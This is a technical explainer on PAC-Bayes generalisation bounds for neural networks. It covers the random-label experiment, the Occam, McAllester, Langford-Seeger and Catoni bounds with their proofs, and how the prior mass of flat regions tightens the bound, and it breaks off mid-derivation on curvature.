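# PAC-Bayes bounds and the volume of solutions: do simpler neural networks generalise better because they fill more of parameter space?

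## What needs explaining, and what is the proposed answer?

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are theorems of statistical learning theory that give an upper limit on the error a trained model will make on new data. Older theorems in the field don't explain why a neural network with more than enough freedom to memorise its training data still predicts new data well, and researchers use PAC-Bayes bounds to study this question. One proposed answer built on these bounds is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that predict well fill far more of parameter space than those that predict badly, so training ends up at settings that predict well.

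### Fitting the data and predicting new data

A neural network computes an output from an input, such as the label "frog" from the pixels of a photograph. The output also depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called the network's parameters or weights. The values of all the parameters together determine which function the network computes. Each complete setting of them is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per parameter. For the networks discussed below, that space has more than a million dimensions.

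Training is a search through parameter space. The engineer chooses a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the correct labels and near zero when they match them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the parameters in many small steps to reduce the loss, calculating each step from a small batch of training examples.

Training error is the share of the training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it would get wrong, on average, on new examples from the same source. Nobody can observe test error directly, so researchers estimate it on examples held back from training. The generalisation gap is the difference between training error and test error. These definitions assume that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. This is a strong assumption about the world, but the puzzle does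 not depend on it, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

A parameter setting with zero training error is called an interpolating solution. Large networks have a great many of them. Even in a linear model, if there are more parameters than training examples, the equations that set each prediction equal to its label generally have infinitely many solutions. These solutions agree on the training examples but can differ on other inputs. Neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still generalise well. This needs explaining because statisticians long took a perfect fit as a warning that a model had fitted chance features of its sample. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a standard textbook's claim that such a model "will typically generalize poorly".

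### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed the difficulty clearly with a simple experiment. They trained several ordinary networks on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They first used the correct labels. Then they replaced every training label with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained the same networks again. Nothing learned from the random labels could help classify new photographs. The architecture, number of parameters and training settings stayed the same.

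| Network | Parameters | Correct labels: training accuracy | Correct labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

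Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The Inception network fitted the training labels perfectly both times, so its generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with correct labels and about 90 with random ones. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any adjustment for the task.

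Regularisers improved the Inception network's generalisation, but most of it was present without them. Regularisers are additions to training meant to limit complexity, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. The results in the table come from runs without weight decay or random cropping of the images. Using both raised the network's test accuracy on correct labels from 85.75% to 89.05%.

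### Why the size of the network cannot settle it

The classical way to guarantee a small gap is to show that the model class, meaning all the functions that the architecture can compute, is not too flexible. Two measures of flexibility are standard:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of examples to which the class can fit every possible pattern of two-way labels.
- Rademacher complexity is how closely, on average, the best function in the class can match coin-flip labels on the examples at hand.

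VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are both far too high to give useful bounds for large networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of networks built from piecewise linear units, a common kind, grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights. In large networks this exceeds the number of training examples. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels, which is close to what the random-label experiment tested, so Zhang and colleagues expect it to be near its maximum of 1, where the corresponding bound is trivial. They also constructed a two-layer network with only 2*n* + *d* weights that can fit any labels on *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For the CIFAR10 training set, with images cropped as in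 their experiment, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

Better estimates of flexibility would not help. A guarantee that depends only on what the network could fit must hold for both runs of the experiment, because the network is the same in both. The gap on random labels is 90 points, so the guarantee can be no lower than that, which makes it useless for the run with correct labels.

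Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the network's effective flexibility, meaning the part of the model class that training can reach, is still too great for the classical guarantee to apply. If that part were small enough, training error and test error would have stayed close, and the random labels would have produced a high training error, but they produced almost none.

Counting parameters is also a poor guide because a family with few parameters can be very flexible. The curves sin(*αx*) have a single parameter, *α*, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a large enough *α* can make the curve oscillate fast enough to match any pattern of labels on suitably placed points.

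The two runs differed only in their labels and, as a result, in the point in parameter space where training stopped. So the explanation must concern the particular solution that training found. It must also account for why training on correct labels avoids bad solutions, which do exist. For example, training a network on the correctly labelled training set plus extra images with wrong labels produces a solution that fits the original training set perfectly but fails on the extra images. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the field still lacked "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple".

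### Flat, sharp and simple

A model with one parameter illustrates the measure that PAC-Bayes supplies. Suppose the parameter can lie anywhere between 0 and 16, and the plot of training loss against it has two valleys that both reach zero. The loss stays low over a length of 2 in the wide valley and 1/64 in the narrow one. The solution at the bottom of the wide valley is called flat, because the parameter can move a good deal before the loss rises, and the solution in the narrow valley is called sharp.

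Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) published a well-known sketch of this kind in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. The intuition is that new data give a slightly different loss curve from the training data. If the curve shifts sideways a little, the loss barely changes for a solution at the bottom of a wide valley, but it may rise a lot for a solution in a narrow one. Width is harder to define when there are many parameters. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, list several definitions in use, including the size of the connected region where the loss stays low, the curvature of the loss at the solution, and the highest loss within a fixed distance of it.

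A flatter minimum is simpler in the sense that its weights can be specified less precisely. Specifying a point in the wide valley takes about 3 bits, enough to say which eighth of the range it lies in. The narrow valley fills only 1/1024 of the range, so it takes about 10 bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* calls a network simple if many of its weights can be given with low precision. The paper relies on the principle of minimum description length, that models that need fewer bits to describe tend to generalise better.

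If the parameter is drawn at random, with every value between 0 and 16 equally likely, it lands in the wide valley with probability 1/8 and in the narrow one with probability 1/1024. Halving 1 three times gives 1/8, and halving it ten times gives 1/1024. These counts, 3 and 10, are also the numbers of bits needed to describe the two valleys, so each extra bit in a valley's description corresponds to half the chance of landing in it.

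"Simple" has other meanings in this literature. It can refer to the compressed size of the file that stores the whole network, or to the length of the shortest computer program that produces the network's function, which is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. No general method computes that length, but Wilson notes that the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on it. Program length is a property of the function, so it is the same at every point in parameter space that produces that function, whereas low precision is a property of a point and its surroundings. Each of these measures also depends on a choice of language. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that one can always replace an encoding that gives a model a short description with another that gives it a long one.

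### The account as four claims

A region's volume can't be measured as a share of the range when the space has a million dimensions and no outer limits, so PAC-Bayes uses a prior, a probability distribution over parameters chosen before looking at the data used in the bound. The prior need not express anyone's beliefs. A natural choice is the bell-shaped distribution from which engineers often draw a network's starting weights. The prior mass of a region is the probability that a random draw from the prior falls inside it, and this is the "volume" that matters for the theorems. In the example above, the prior was uniform between 0 and 16, and the two valleys had masses of 1/8 and 1/1024.

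The proposed answer to the random-label puzzle is that some fairly simple function can fit the correct labels on real photographs, and such functions have a good deal of prior mass. Training finds one of them, and the bound on its test error is low. Only complicated functions can fit random labels, and these have almost no prior mass, so the bound is useless, as it should be. This answer may have other faults, but it has the right form, because the prior mass of the functions that fit the labels can differ between two runs of the same network. Wilson goes further and argues that PAC-Bayes had already provided the missing "precise formal measure".

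The answer rests on four separate claims:

1. The more prior mass there is on parameter settings that fit the training data, the better the guarantee on test error.
2. Flat regions have more prior mass than sharp ones.
3. Simple functions have more prior mass than complicated ones.
4. Training arrives at solutions roughly in proportion to their prior mass.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) divide the explanation into only two assumptions, that flat solutions generalise better and that gradient descent is biased towards large volumes. They argue that either can fail. Separating the four claims matters because people often defend one with evidence for another.

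The link between mass and the guarantee is a mathematical result that holds for any prior and, as Wilson emphasises, for a solution found by any training method. It would therefore hold even if mass had no effect on which solution training finds. The guarantee only sets an upper limit on test error, though, so a solution in a tiny region may have a very low test error despite its poor guarantee.

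A flat region's mass depends on the prior as well as on the region's width. The one-parameter picture suggests that flat regions have more mass because they are wider, and this effect seems much larger in high dimension. Fan and colleagues point out that a region twice as wide along each of *N* parameters has 2<sup>*N*</sup> times the volume. But under a bell-shaped prior, a wide region far from the centre can have less mass than a narrow region close to it.

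Flatness concerns local volume, the mass around one solution. The claim about simple functions concerns function volume, the total mass of all the parameter settings that compute the same function, which are often far apart. A simple function could have a large function volume made up of many small, sharp pieces, in which case claim 3 would be true for reasons unrelated to flatness. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, regard the abundance of simple functions as the more basic fact, and the large volume of solutions that generalise as a consequence of it. Even then, the abundance helps only if a simple function predicts the data well.

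Claim 4 is the core of the volume hypothesis, which researchers define in different ways. It could be false even if the other three claims are true, because gradient descent follows the slope of the loss from a starting point rather than drawing parameters at random. In linear models, for example, Zhang and colleagues show that the curvature of the loss is the same at every interpolating solution, so flatness cannot distinguish between them, and that SGD that starts from zero and reaches a perfect fit always ends at the solution with the smallest weights overall. Claim 4 could also be true but unhelpful, because if most of the mass lay on functions that predict badly, a procedure that picked solutions in exact proportion to their mass would usually produce bad networks.

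## What does a PAC-Bayes bound say, and why does it hold?

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average test error over a distribution of parameter settings to the average training error plus a penalty. The penalty grows as the distribution moves away from a prior chosen before the data arrived. Most of the idea is already in an older, simpler theorem about one function at a time.

### One function at a time

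Suppose a network can compute only a countable set of functions, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Call each of these functions a hypothesis, *h*. Before looking at the training data, choose a prior that gives each hypothesis a probability *P*(*h*). Let *r*(*h*) be the training error of the hypothesis on *n* examples and *R*(*h*) its test error, and pick a small probability of failure *δ*, say 0.05. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ* over the draw of the training examples, every hypothesis satisfies

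*R*(*h*) ≤ *r*(*h*) + √( (ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*n*) ).

This is the countable-hypothesis bound, or Occam bound. The proof starts with a single hypothesis *h*, chosen before seeing the data. Its training error *r*(*h*) is an average of *n* independent zeros and ones, with expected value *R*(*h*). Hoeffding's inequality implies that *R*(*h*) exceeds *r*(*h*) by *t* or more with probability at most *e*<sup>−2*nt*²</sup>.

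That is enough only if the hypothesis is chosen without using the data. Training selects a hypothesis because its training error is low, and that error may be low by luck. The proof therefore has to cover every hypothesis at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. The total allowed chance of failure is *δ*, and the prior divides it among the hypotheses, giving *h* the share *P*(*h*) × *δ*. The shares add up to *δ* because the prior probabilities add up to 1. Setting *e*<sup>−2*nt*²</sup> equal to the share for *h* and solving for *t* gives the square root in the bound. A hypothesis with little prior mass gets a small share, so it needs a wide margin *t*.

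McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, interprets the logarithm of 1/*P*(*h*) as the description length of the hypothesis. Each extra bit halves the prior mass and adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the numerator. With 50,000 training examples, no training errors and *δ* = 0.05, the bound guarantees a test error of at most 8.3% for a hypothesis of 1,000 bits. The limit rises to 26% at 10,000 bits and 83% at 100,000 bits.

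If the prior is uniform over *M* hypotheses, ln(1/*P*(*h*)) is ln *M*, and the theorem becomes the textbook bound for a finite class. This bound works well for small classes. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, where the best classifier gets 26% of the examples wrong and the bound is 32.2%. For networks, the bound is useless. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, applies the Occam bound to parameters stored with a fixed number of bits each. The small Inception network of the random-label experiment has 1,649,402 weights. At 32 bits per weight, a uniform prior makes every hypothesis about 53 million bits long, and with 50,000 images the bound is 19, although an error rate can't exceed 1. A useful bound needs a prior that gives some hypotheses much more probability than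 others, and training has to end at one of the more probable ones. Langford (2005) proved that the Occam bound cannot be improved without some extra information.

Zero training error is one such piece of information. A hypothesis whose test error is above *ε* gets all *n* training examples right with probability at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is less than *e*<sup>−*εn*</sup>. With the same division of *δ*, every hypothesis that fits the data perfectly has a test error of at most (ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*, with no square root. For the 1,000-bit hypothesis, this lowers the limit from 8.3% to 1.4%. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) presents this as McAllester's "preliminary" bound, the simplest precursor of the PAC-Bayes theorems.

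### From a function to a distribution

The Occam bound breaks down if the weights can be any real numbers. A bell-shaped prior spreads its mass over a continuum, so any single point has a probability of zero, and ln(1/0) is infinite. Wilson points out that this is no obstacle in practice, because a network on a computer has weights of finite precision and so belongs to a finite class. PAC-Bayes deals with the difficulty differently, by giving up on single points. After training, choose a distribution *Q* over parameter settings, the posterior. Let *r*(*Q*) and *R*(*Q*) be the training error and test error averaged over settings drawn from *Q*. In place of the description length comes the KL divergence,

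KL(*Q*‖*P*) = the average, over settings *w* drawn from *Q*, of ln(*Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*)),

where *Q*(*w*) and *P*(*w*) are probabilities or, for continuous weights, densities. It is zero if *Q* and *P* are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if *Q* puts mass somewhere that *P* rules out.

For a countable class, the KL divergence of a posterior that puts all its mass on one hypothesis is ln(1/*P*(*h*)), as before. Spreading the posterior over several hypotheses can reduce the divergence. Suppose 1,024 hypotheses fit the data equally well and each has prior mass 2<sup>−20</sup>. A posterior on any one of them has a divergence of 20 bits, while a posterior spread evenly over all of them has a divergence of 10 bits. The KL divergence of such a posterior is the logarithm of one over the prior mass it covers, which is how volume enters the theorems.

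McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved guarantees of this kind for any prior on any class of models. The earliest theorem, from 1998, allowed only posteriors made by cutting the prior down to a subset of models and rescaling it. A later version allows any posterior at all, and in the form McAllester published in 2003 it reads

*R*(*Q*) ≤ *r*(*Q*) + √( (KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(1/*δ*) + ln *n* + 2) / (2*n* − 1) ).

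Apart from some small logarithmic terms, this is the Occam bound with the KL divergence in place of ln(1/*P*(*h*)).

John Langford and Matthias Seeger found a tighter version. It measures the gap between training and test error with the binary KL divergence, kl(*q*‖*p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), which is the KL divergence between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities *q* and *p*. With a constant that Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, improved, the theorem is

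kl(*r*(*Q*)‖*R*(*Q*)) ≤ (KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/*δ*)) / *n*.

If *c* is the right-hand side of this inequality, the limit on test error is the largest *p* for which kl(*r*(*Q*)‖*p*) is at most *c*. This limit has no simple formula, but a computer can find it in a few steps. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, compare it with a common shortcut. The shortcut uses the fact that kl(*q*‖*p*) is at least 2(*q* − *p*)², so the test error is at most *r*(*Q*) + √(*c*/2), which is McAllester's square-root form again. This limit is much looser than the exact one when the training error is close to zero. If the training error is zero and *c* is 0.02, the exact limit is 2.0% and the shortcut gives 10%. Large networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, so the choice of theorem matters for them.

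Olivier Catoni's bound has no square root. In the notation of Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, it is

*R*(*Q*) ≤ *r*(*Q*) + *λ* KL(*Q*‖*P*) + *λ* ln(1/*δ*) + 1/(8*nλ*),

for any positive number *λ* fixed in advance. (Alquier's *λ* is one over this one.) A small *λ* makes the KL divergence cheap but inflates the last term. The best compromise turns the three penalty terms into √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(1/*δ*))/(2*n*)), the square root of the Occam bound once more.

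### Why it holds for every posterior

Catoni's bound has the shortest proof. On any training set, some parameter settings perform better than they would on new data. The proof shows that, on most training sets, these settings have little prior mass. A posterior can still concentrate on them, but only if its KL divergence from the prior is large. The steps below follow Alquier's proof, with the last two swapped.

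1. Fix one parameter setting *w*. Hoeffding's inequality, in a version for exponentials, shows that exp((*R*(*w*) − *r*(*w*))/*λ*), averaged over all the training sets that could have come up, is at most exp(1/(8*nλ*²)).
2. Now average over settings *w* drawn from the prior as well. The limit was the same for each *w*, so it also holds for this double average. Swap the order of the two averages. For each training set, let *X* be the average of exp((*R*(*w*) − *r*(*w*))/*λ*) over the prior. The average of *X* over training sets is at most exp(1/(8*nλ*²)).
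3. *X* is never negative. Markov's inequality says that such a quantity exceeds 1/*δ* times its average with probability at most *δ*. So, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, ln *X* is at most 1/(8*nλ*²) + ln(1/*δ*).
4. Change the measure from *P* to *Q*. For any function *f* of the parameters, the average of *f* over *Q* is at most KL(*Q*‖*P*) plus the logarithm of the average of *e*<sup>*f*</sup> over *P*. This is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. With *f* = (*R*(*w*) − *r*(*w*))/*λ*, the logarithm is ln *X*, and multiplying through by *λ* gives the bound.

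To prove the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, we can write the average of *e*<sup>*f*</sup> over *P* as an average over *Q* by multiplying *e*<sup>*f*</sup> by *P*(*w*)/*Q*(*w*), which gives exp(*f* − ln(*Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*))). The exponential function is convex, so the average of this exponential over *Q* is at least the exponential of the average exponent. That average exponent is the average of *f* over *Q* minus KL(*Q*‖*P*).

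The probabilistic part of the proof ends at step 3, before *Q* appears in step 4. If the inequality in step 3 holds for the training set, step 4 follows by algebra for every *Q*. An engineer can therefore look at the data, train by any method, try a thousand posteriors and report the one with the lowest bound, without increasing the failure probability *δ*. The Occam bound gets the same freedom from a union bound, which requires a list of hypotheses to sum over.

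The other theorems follow from the same steps. The proof of the Langford-Seeger bound uses *n* kl(*r*(*w*)‖*R*(*w*)) in place of (*R*(*w*) − *r*(*w*))/*λ*. Maurer proved that the exponential of this quantity averages at most 2√*n* over training sets if *n* is at least 8, and that the order √*n* is the best possible. The rest of the proof is the same, except for one extra use of convexity at the end. Other convex measures of the gap between the two errors give more bounds, but according to Alquier, none of them seems able to improve on the binary KL divergence on average, apart from the small logarithmic term.

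### What the proof assumes

Step 1 requires the examples to be independent draws from one distribution and the loss to be bounded. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, but the cross-entropy loss that engineers usually minimise in training has no upper limit. Dziugaite and Roy therefore train with a smooth loss and then evaluate the bound on the error rate. For unbounded losses, McAllester suggests choosing a ceiling and counting any larger loss as equal to it.

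The prior must not depend on the training data, because otherwise step 2 could not swap the order of the averages. If it did, one could set *P* equal to *Q* after training, and the KL divergence would be zero for any network, even one that had memorised random labels. Researchers can still build a prior from one part of the data and evaluate the bound on the rest.

PAC-Bayes theorems hold for any prior. In Bayesian statistics, by contrast, the prior and the data belong to a single probability model, and the conclusions depend on that model. McAllester stresses that the PAC-Bayes theorems assume no connection between the prior and the distribution that produces the data. If the prior is poor, the theorem still holds, but the KL divergence is large. The number of parameters, the architecture and the training method affect the bound only through the training error and the KL divergence.

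Catoni's *λ* must also be fixed in advance, although the best value depends on the posterior. Another union bound lets us choose *k* candidate values before seeing the data, divide *δ* equally among them, and use whichever gives the tightest bound. This adds ln *k* to the KL divergence. For 100 candidates that is about 4.6 nats, which is negligible when a network's KL divergence is typically thousands of nats.

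### The Gibbs posterior and a worked example

For a given prior, data set and *λ*, the Gibbs posterior is the only posterior that minimises Catoni's bound. It multiplies the prior density at each setting by exp(−*r*(*w*)/*λ*) and rescales the result so that the total is 1. Settings with a high training error lose nearly all their mass, while settings with equal training error keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the prior. When *λ* is large, the posterior hardly differs from the prior, and as *λ* shrinks, the posterior concentrates on the settings with the lowest training error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues call *λ* a temperature, as in physics. In *PAC-Bayesian Inductive and Transductive Learning*, Catoni (2006) associates an effective temperature with any posterior by relating it to a Gibbs posterior.

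The recipe resembles Bayes' rule, with the training error in place of the log-likelihood. McAllester showed in 2003 that a Gibbs posterior is also optimal for the square-root bound when the class is finite. Nobody can compute the Gibbs posterior exactly for a sizeable network, so researchers usually settle for the best Gaussian *Q* they can find.

Catoni's bound is easy to compute for a class of two predictors, an example from Picard-Weibel and colleagues. On 500 training examples, one predictor makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. The prior gives each a probability of 1/2, *λ* is 0.01 and *δ* is 0.05. The Gibbs posterior multiplies the weight of the bad predictor by *e*<sup>−50</sup>, about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup>, so nearly all the probability moves to the good one. The bound then adds up as follows.

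| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average training error | 1/2 × 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> | 0.0000 |
| KL divergence, times *λ* | 0.01 × ln 2 | 0.0069 |
| Confidence, times *λ* | 0.01 × ln 20 | 0.0300 |
| Sample size | 1/(8 × 500 × 0.01) | 0.0250 |
| Total | | 0.062 |

The test error is therefore at most 6.2%, with 95% confidence. Choosing between two predictors adds only 0.7 percentage points to this bound. The rest comes from requiring 95% confidence and having only 500 examples, and would remain even if the predictor had been chosen in advance.

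Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare this with a prior that puts all its mass on a single predictor with a training error of 10%. The KL divergence is now zero, because the only posterior allowed is the prior itself. But the bound rises to 0.1 + 0.030 + 0.025, or 15.5%, even though the average training error under the prior falls from 25% to 10%. A prior can put half its mass on a bad predictor with little effect on the bound, as long as it puts a substantial share on a good one.

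The other theorems give different limits for the same Gibbs posterior. McAllester's 2003 bound gives 10.9%, while the Langford-Seeger bound with Maurer's constant gives 1.5%, mostly because it is tighter when the training error is zero. The Occam bound for perfect fits, applied to the good predictor alone, gives 0.7%.

### A network with random weights

These theorems bound *R*(*Q*), the test error of a stochastic network that draws a fresh set of weights from *Q* for each prediction. In practice, engineers deploy a single trained set of weights, and PAC-Bayes researchers typically centre *Q* on those weights. The average error over *Q* does not determine the error at the centre, because any single point under a bell-shaped *Q* has probability zero and its error does not affect the average.

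Part of the gap is easy to close. For two-way classification, suppose we label each input by a majority vote of the networks in *Q*. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of *Q* is wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice *R*(*Q*). Alquier also gives a theorem for a single setting drawn once from *Q* and kept. In that version, the logarithm of *Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*) at the drawn setting replaces the KL divergence, and the probability 1 − *δ* is over both the draw and the data. However, the theorem applies to one posterior, chosen by a fixed rule, rather than to all posteriors at once. The drawn setting is also far from the trained one, typically about 1,000*σ* away when each of a million weights is perturbed by noise of standard deviation *σ*.

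One option for bounding the trained weights themselves is to use the Occam bound. Wilson notes that it applies directly to a deterministic network, and that the compressed file size can serve as the description length. The drawback is that the description must specify one exact setting of the weights, even if thousands of neighbouring settings would work equally well.

The alternative is to show that the centre and its neighbours mostly make the same predictions. Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, do this with a margin, counting a training example as correct only if the right class scores at least *γ* higher than every other class. A small random change to the weights seldom moves the scores by that much, so a network that classifies an example with a wide margin will generally still classify it correctly after the change. This lets them move from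 the trained network to the stochastic one, apply a PAC-Bayes bound there, and move back. The resulting bound contains the margin error on the training data, a KL term, and a term that shrinks exponentially as *γ* grows.

Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, complicate the argument because a change in the weights can switch units on or off. Earlier proofs handled this by limiting how fast the whole network's output could change. That limit is a product of one number per layer, and it can be so large that the generalisation bound becomes useless. Banerjee and colleagues avoid the product by treating the ReLU network, for any one input, as a linear network made of its active connections. Their proof needs an additional margin that depends on the size of the weights. Their bound applies to ordinary trained networks, but they did not try to tighten it numerically.

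### What an upper limit leaves open

The theorems do not guarantee that the solution with the smaller bound has the lower test error. If one network has a bound of 10% and another a bound of 30%, their test errors could be 8% and 2%. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the bounds were between 16% and 22%, while the error on held-out data was around 3%. With a gap that large, ranking networks by their bounds could easily put them in the wrong order. The bound also depends on which theorem is used. In the two-predictor example, it ranged from 0.7% to 10.9% for what was in effect the same predictor.

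The choice of prior can also reverse which hypothesis has the lower bound. Suppose two hypotheses fit the training data perfectly, one with prior mass 1/2 and the other with prior mass 1/1000. The Occam bound is lower for the first. If someone had swapped the two masses before seeing the data, the theorem would still hold and the bound would be lower for the second, but neither hypothesis's test error would change. An argument that solutions with more prior mass predict better therefore needs evidence that the chosen prior suits the problem.

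The theorems also set no lower limit on the test error of a solution with a large penalty. Alquier proves a version of Catoni's bound with the two errors swapped, in which the training error is at most the test error plus the same penalty. When the training error is zero, this inequality holds whatever the test error is.

*R*(*Q*) is the error on new examples from the distribution that produced the training set. The right-hand side of the bound depends only on the training data, the prior and the posterior, so it does not account for a later change in distribution, such as from photographs to X-rays. The bound also assumes that the *n* training examples are independent. Consecutive frames of one video are not, and counting a thousand of them as a thousand independent examples can make the bound much too low.

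## Why does a large region of good parameters tighten the bound?

The complexity term in a PAC-Bayes bound is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. If the posterior is the prior restricted to one region of parameter space, this divergence is the logarithm of one over the region's prior mass. A larger region has more prior mass, which makes the divergence smaller and tightens the upper bound on test error, as long as the networks in the region fit the training data.

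### From prior mass to a limit on test error

Call the region *A* and its prior mass *P*(*A*). To restrict the prior to *A*, set the density to zero outside *A* and divide it by *P*(*A*) inside, so that the total is 1 again. For every setting *w* in *A*, the ratio *Q*(*w*)/*P*(*w*) is then 1/*P*(*A*). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, and the ratio is the same everywhere in *A*, so

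KL(*Q*‖*P*) = ln(1/*P*(*A*)).

No posterior inside *A* has a smaller divergence from the prior than the restricted prior does. For any distribution on *A*, the divergence from the prior is ln(1/*P*(*A*)) plus the divergence from the restricted prior, and the second term is never negative.

For example, if every setting in *A* has zero training error, the Langford-Seeger bound with 60,000 training examples and *δ* = 0.05 limits test error to 1 − *e*<sup>−*c*</sup>, where *c* is (KL(*Q*‖*P*) + 9.2)/60,000.

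| Prior mass of the region | KL divergence (nats) | Limit on test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−100</sup> | 230 | 0.4% |
| 10<sup>−1,000</sup> | 2,303 | 3.8% |
| 10<sup>−10,000</sup> | 23,026 | 32% |
| 10<sup>−100,000</sup> | 230,259 | 98% |

The bound can be useful even when the region's mass is tiny, because it depends on the logarithm of the mass, divided by the number of examples. For two-way classification, where guessing is right 50% of the time, the bound beats guessing as long as the mass is above about 10<sup>−18,000</sup>. Trained networks can sit in regions with far less mass. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) puts the mass around one small language model at about 10<sup>−360,000,000</sup>.

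### The cost of each direction

The volume of a box is the product of its widths, so the logarithm of the volume is a sum with one term per direction. Bell-shaped distributions give a similar sum. Let the prior have standard deviation *σ* in every direction, and let the posterior have the same centre but standard deviation *s* in one of them. That direction adds

½ (*s*²/*σ*² − 1 − ln(*s*²/*σ*²))

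nats to the KL divergence. If the network only works when the parameter is accurate to about *σ*/100, then *s* = *σ*/100 and the cost is 4.1 nats. This is ln 100, the logarithm of the ratio of the two widths, which is about 4.6, minus about 0.5. Each further tenfold increase in precision costs 2.3 nats more.

If the training loss does not depend on the direction at all, the posterior can be as wide as the prior, and the direction adds nothing to the KL divergence. Flatness beyond the prior's width does not tighten the bound further. A posterior twice as wide as the prior would add 0.8 nats, so it is better to keep *s* = *σ* even if the loss stays low much further out.

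Suppose two networks each have a million parameters and are trained on 60,000 examples. In the first, 1,000 directions need a precision of *σ*/100 and the rest are unconstrained. Its KL divergence is about 4,100 nats, and if the average training error is close to zero, the limit on test error is 6.6%. In the second, all million directions need that precision, so the KL divergence is 4.1 million nats and the limit is indistinguishable from 100%. The limits differ only because the networks have different numbers of constrained directions. With two classes, the limit stays below the 50% error of random guessing up to about 10,000 constrained directions, or 1% of the total.

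So far the posterior and the prior have had the same centre. If their centres are a distance *m* apart in some direction, that direction adds a further *m*²/(2*σ*²) nats to the KL divergence. A shift of one prior width adds only half a nat, but the same shift in each of a million weights adds 500,000 nats, far too much for a useful bound. This term applies only in directions where the posterior has to stay near the trained value. In a free direction, the posterior can be the same as the prior, wherever training left the weight.

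Dziugaite and Roy reduce the distance *m* by centring the prior on the network's random starting weights instead of zero. This is allowed because the centre can be any point fixed in advance, and the starting weights do not depend on the data. *m* is then how far training moved the weights.

Regions of other shapes behave similarly. Scherlis and Belrose calculate the KL divergence between a posterior spread uniformly over a region of any shape and a bell-shaped prior. For a given prior, the divergence depends only on the region's ordinary volume and the average squared distance of its points from the prior's centre, with distance measured in units of the prior's width.

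### From width to curvature

The best width for the posterior depends on how steeply the loss rises. The Gibbs posterior minimises the average training loss plus KL(*Q*‖*P*)/*β*, where *β*, the inverse temperature, is one over the *λ* of Catoni's bound. The calculation needs a smooth loss because the error rate changes in steps and has no useful curvature.

Suppose the loss is quadratic near a minimum, so that moving a distance *u* in direction *i* raises it by ½*h<sub>i</sub>u*². Each *h<sub>i</sub>* is an eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and measures the curvature in direction *i*. If the prior is centred at the minimum, the calculation for a single direction goes as follows.

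1. The Gibbs posterior multiplies the prior's bell curve, exp(−*u*²/(2*σ*²)), by exp(−*βhu*²/2). The product is a narrower bell curve with 1/*s*² = 1/*σ*² + *βh*, so *σ*²/*s*² = 1 + *βσ*²*h*.
2. Its KL divergence from the prior is ½(*s*²/*σ*² − 1 + ln(1 + *βσ*²*h*)).
3. The average rise in loss is ½*hs*². Multiplied by *β*, this is ½(1 − *s*²/*σ*²).
4. When we add the two, everything cancels except ½ ln(1 + *βσ*²*h*).

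Over all directions, the total is

½ Σ ln(1 + *βσ*²*h<sub>i</sub>*).

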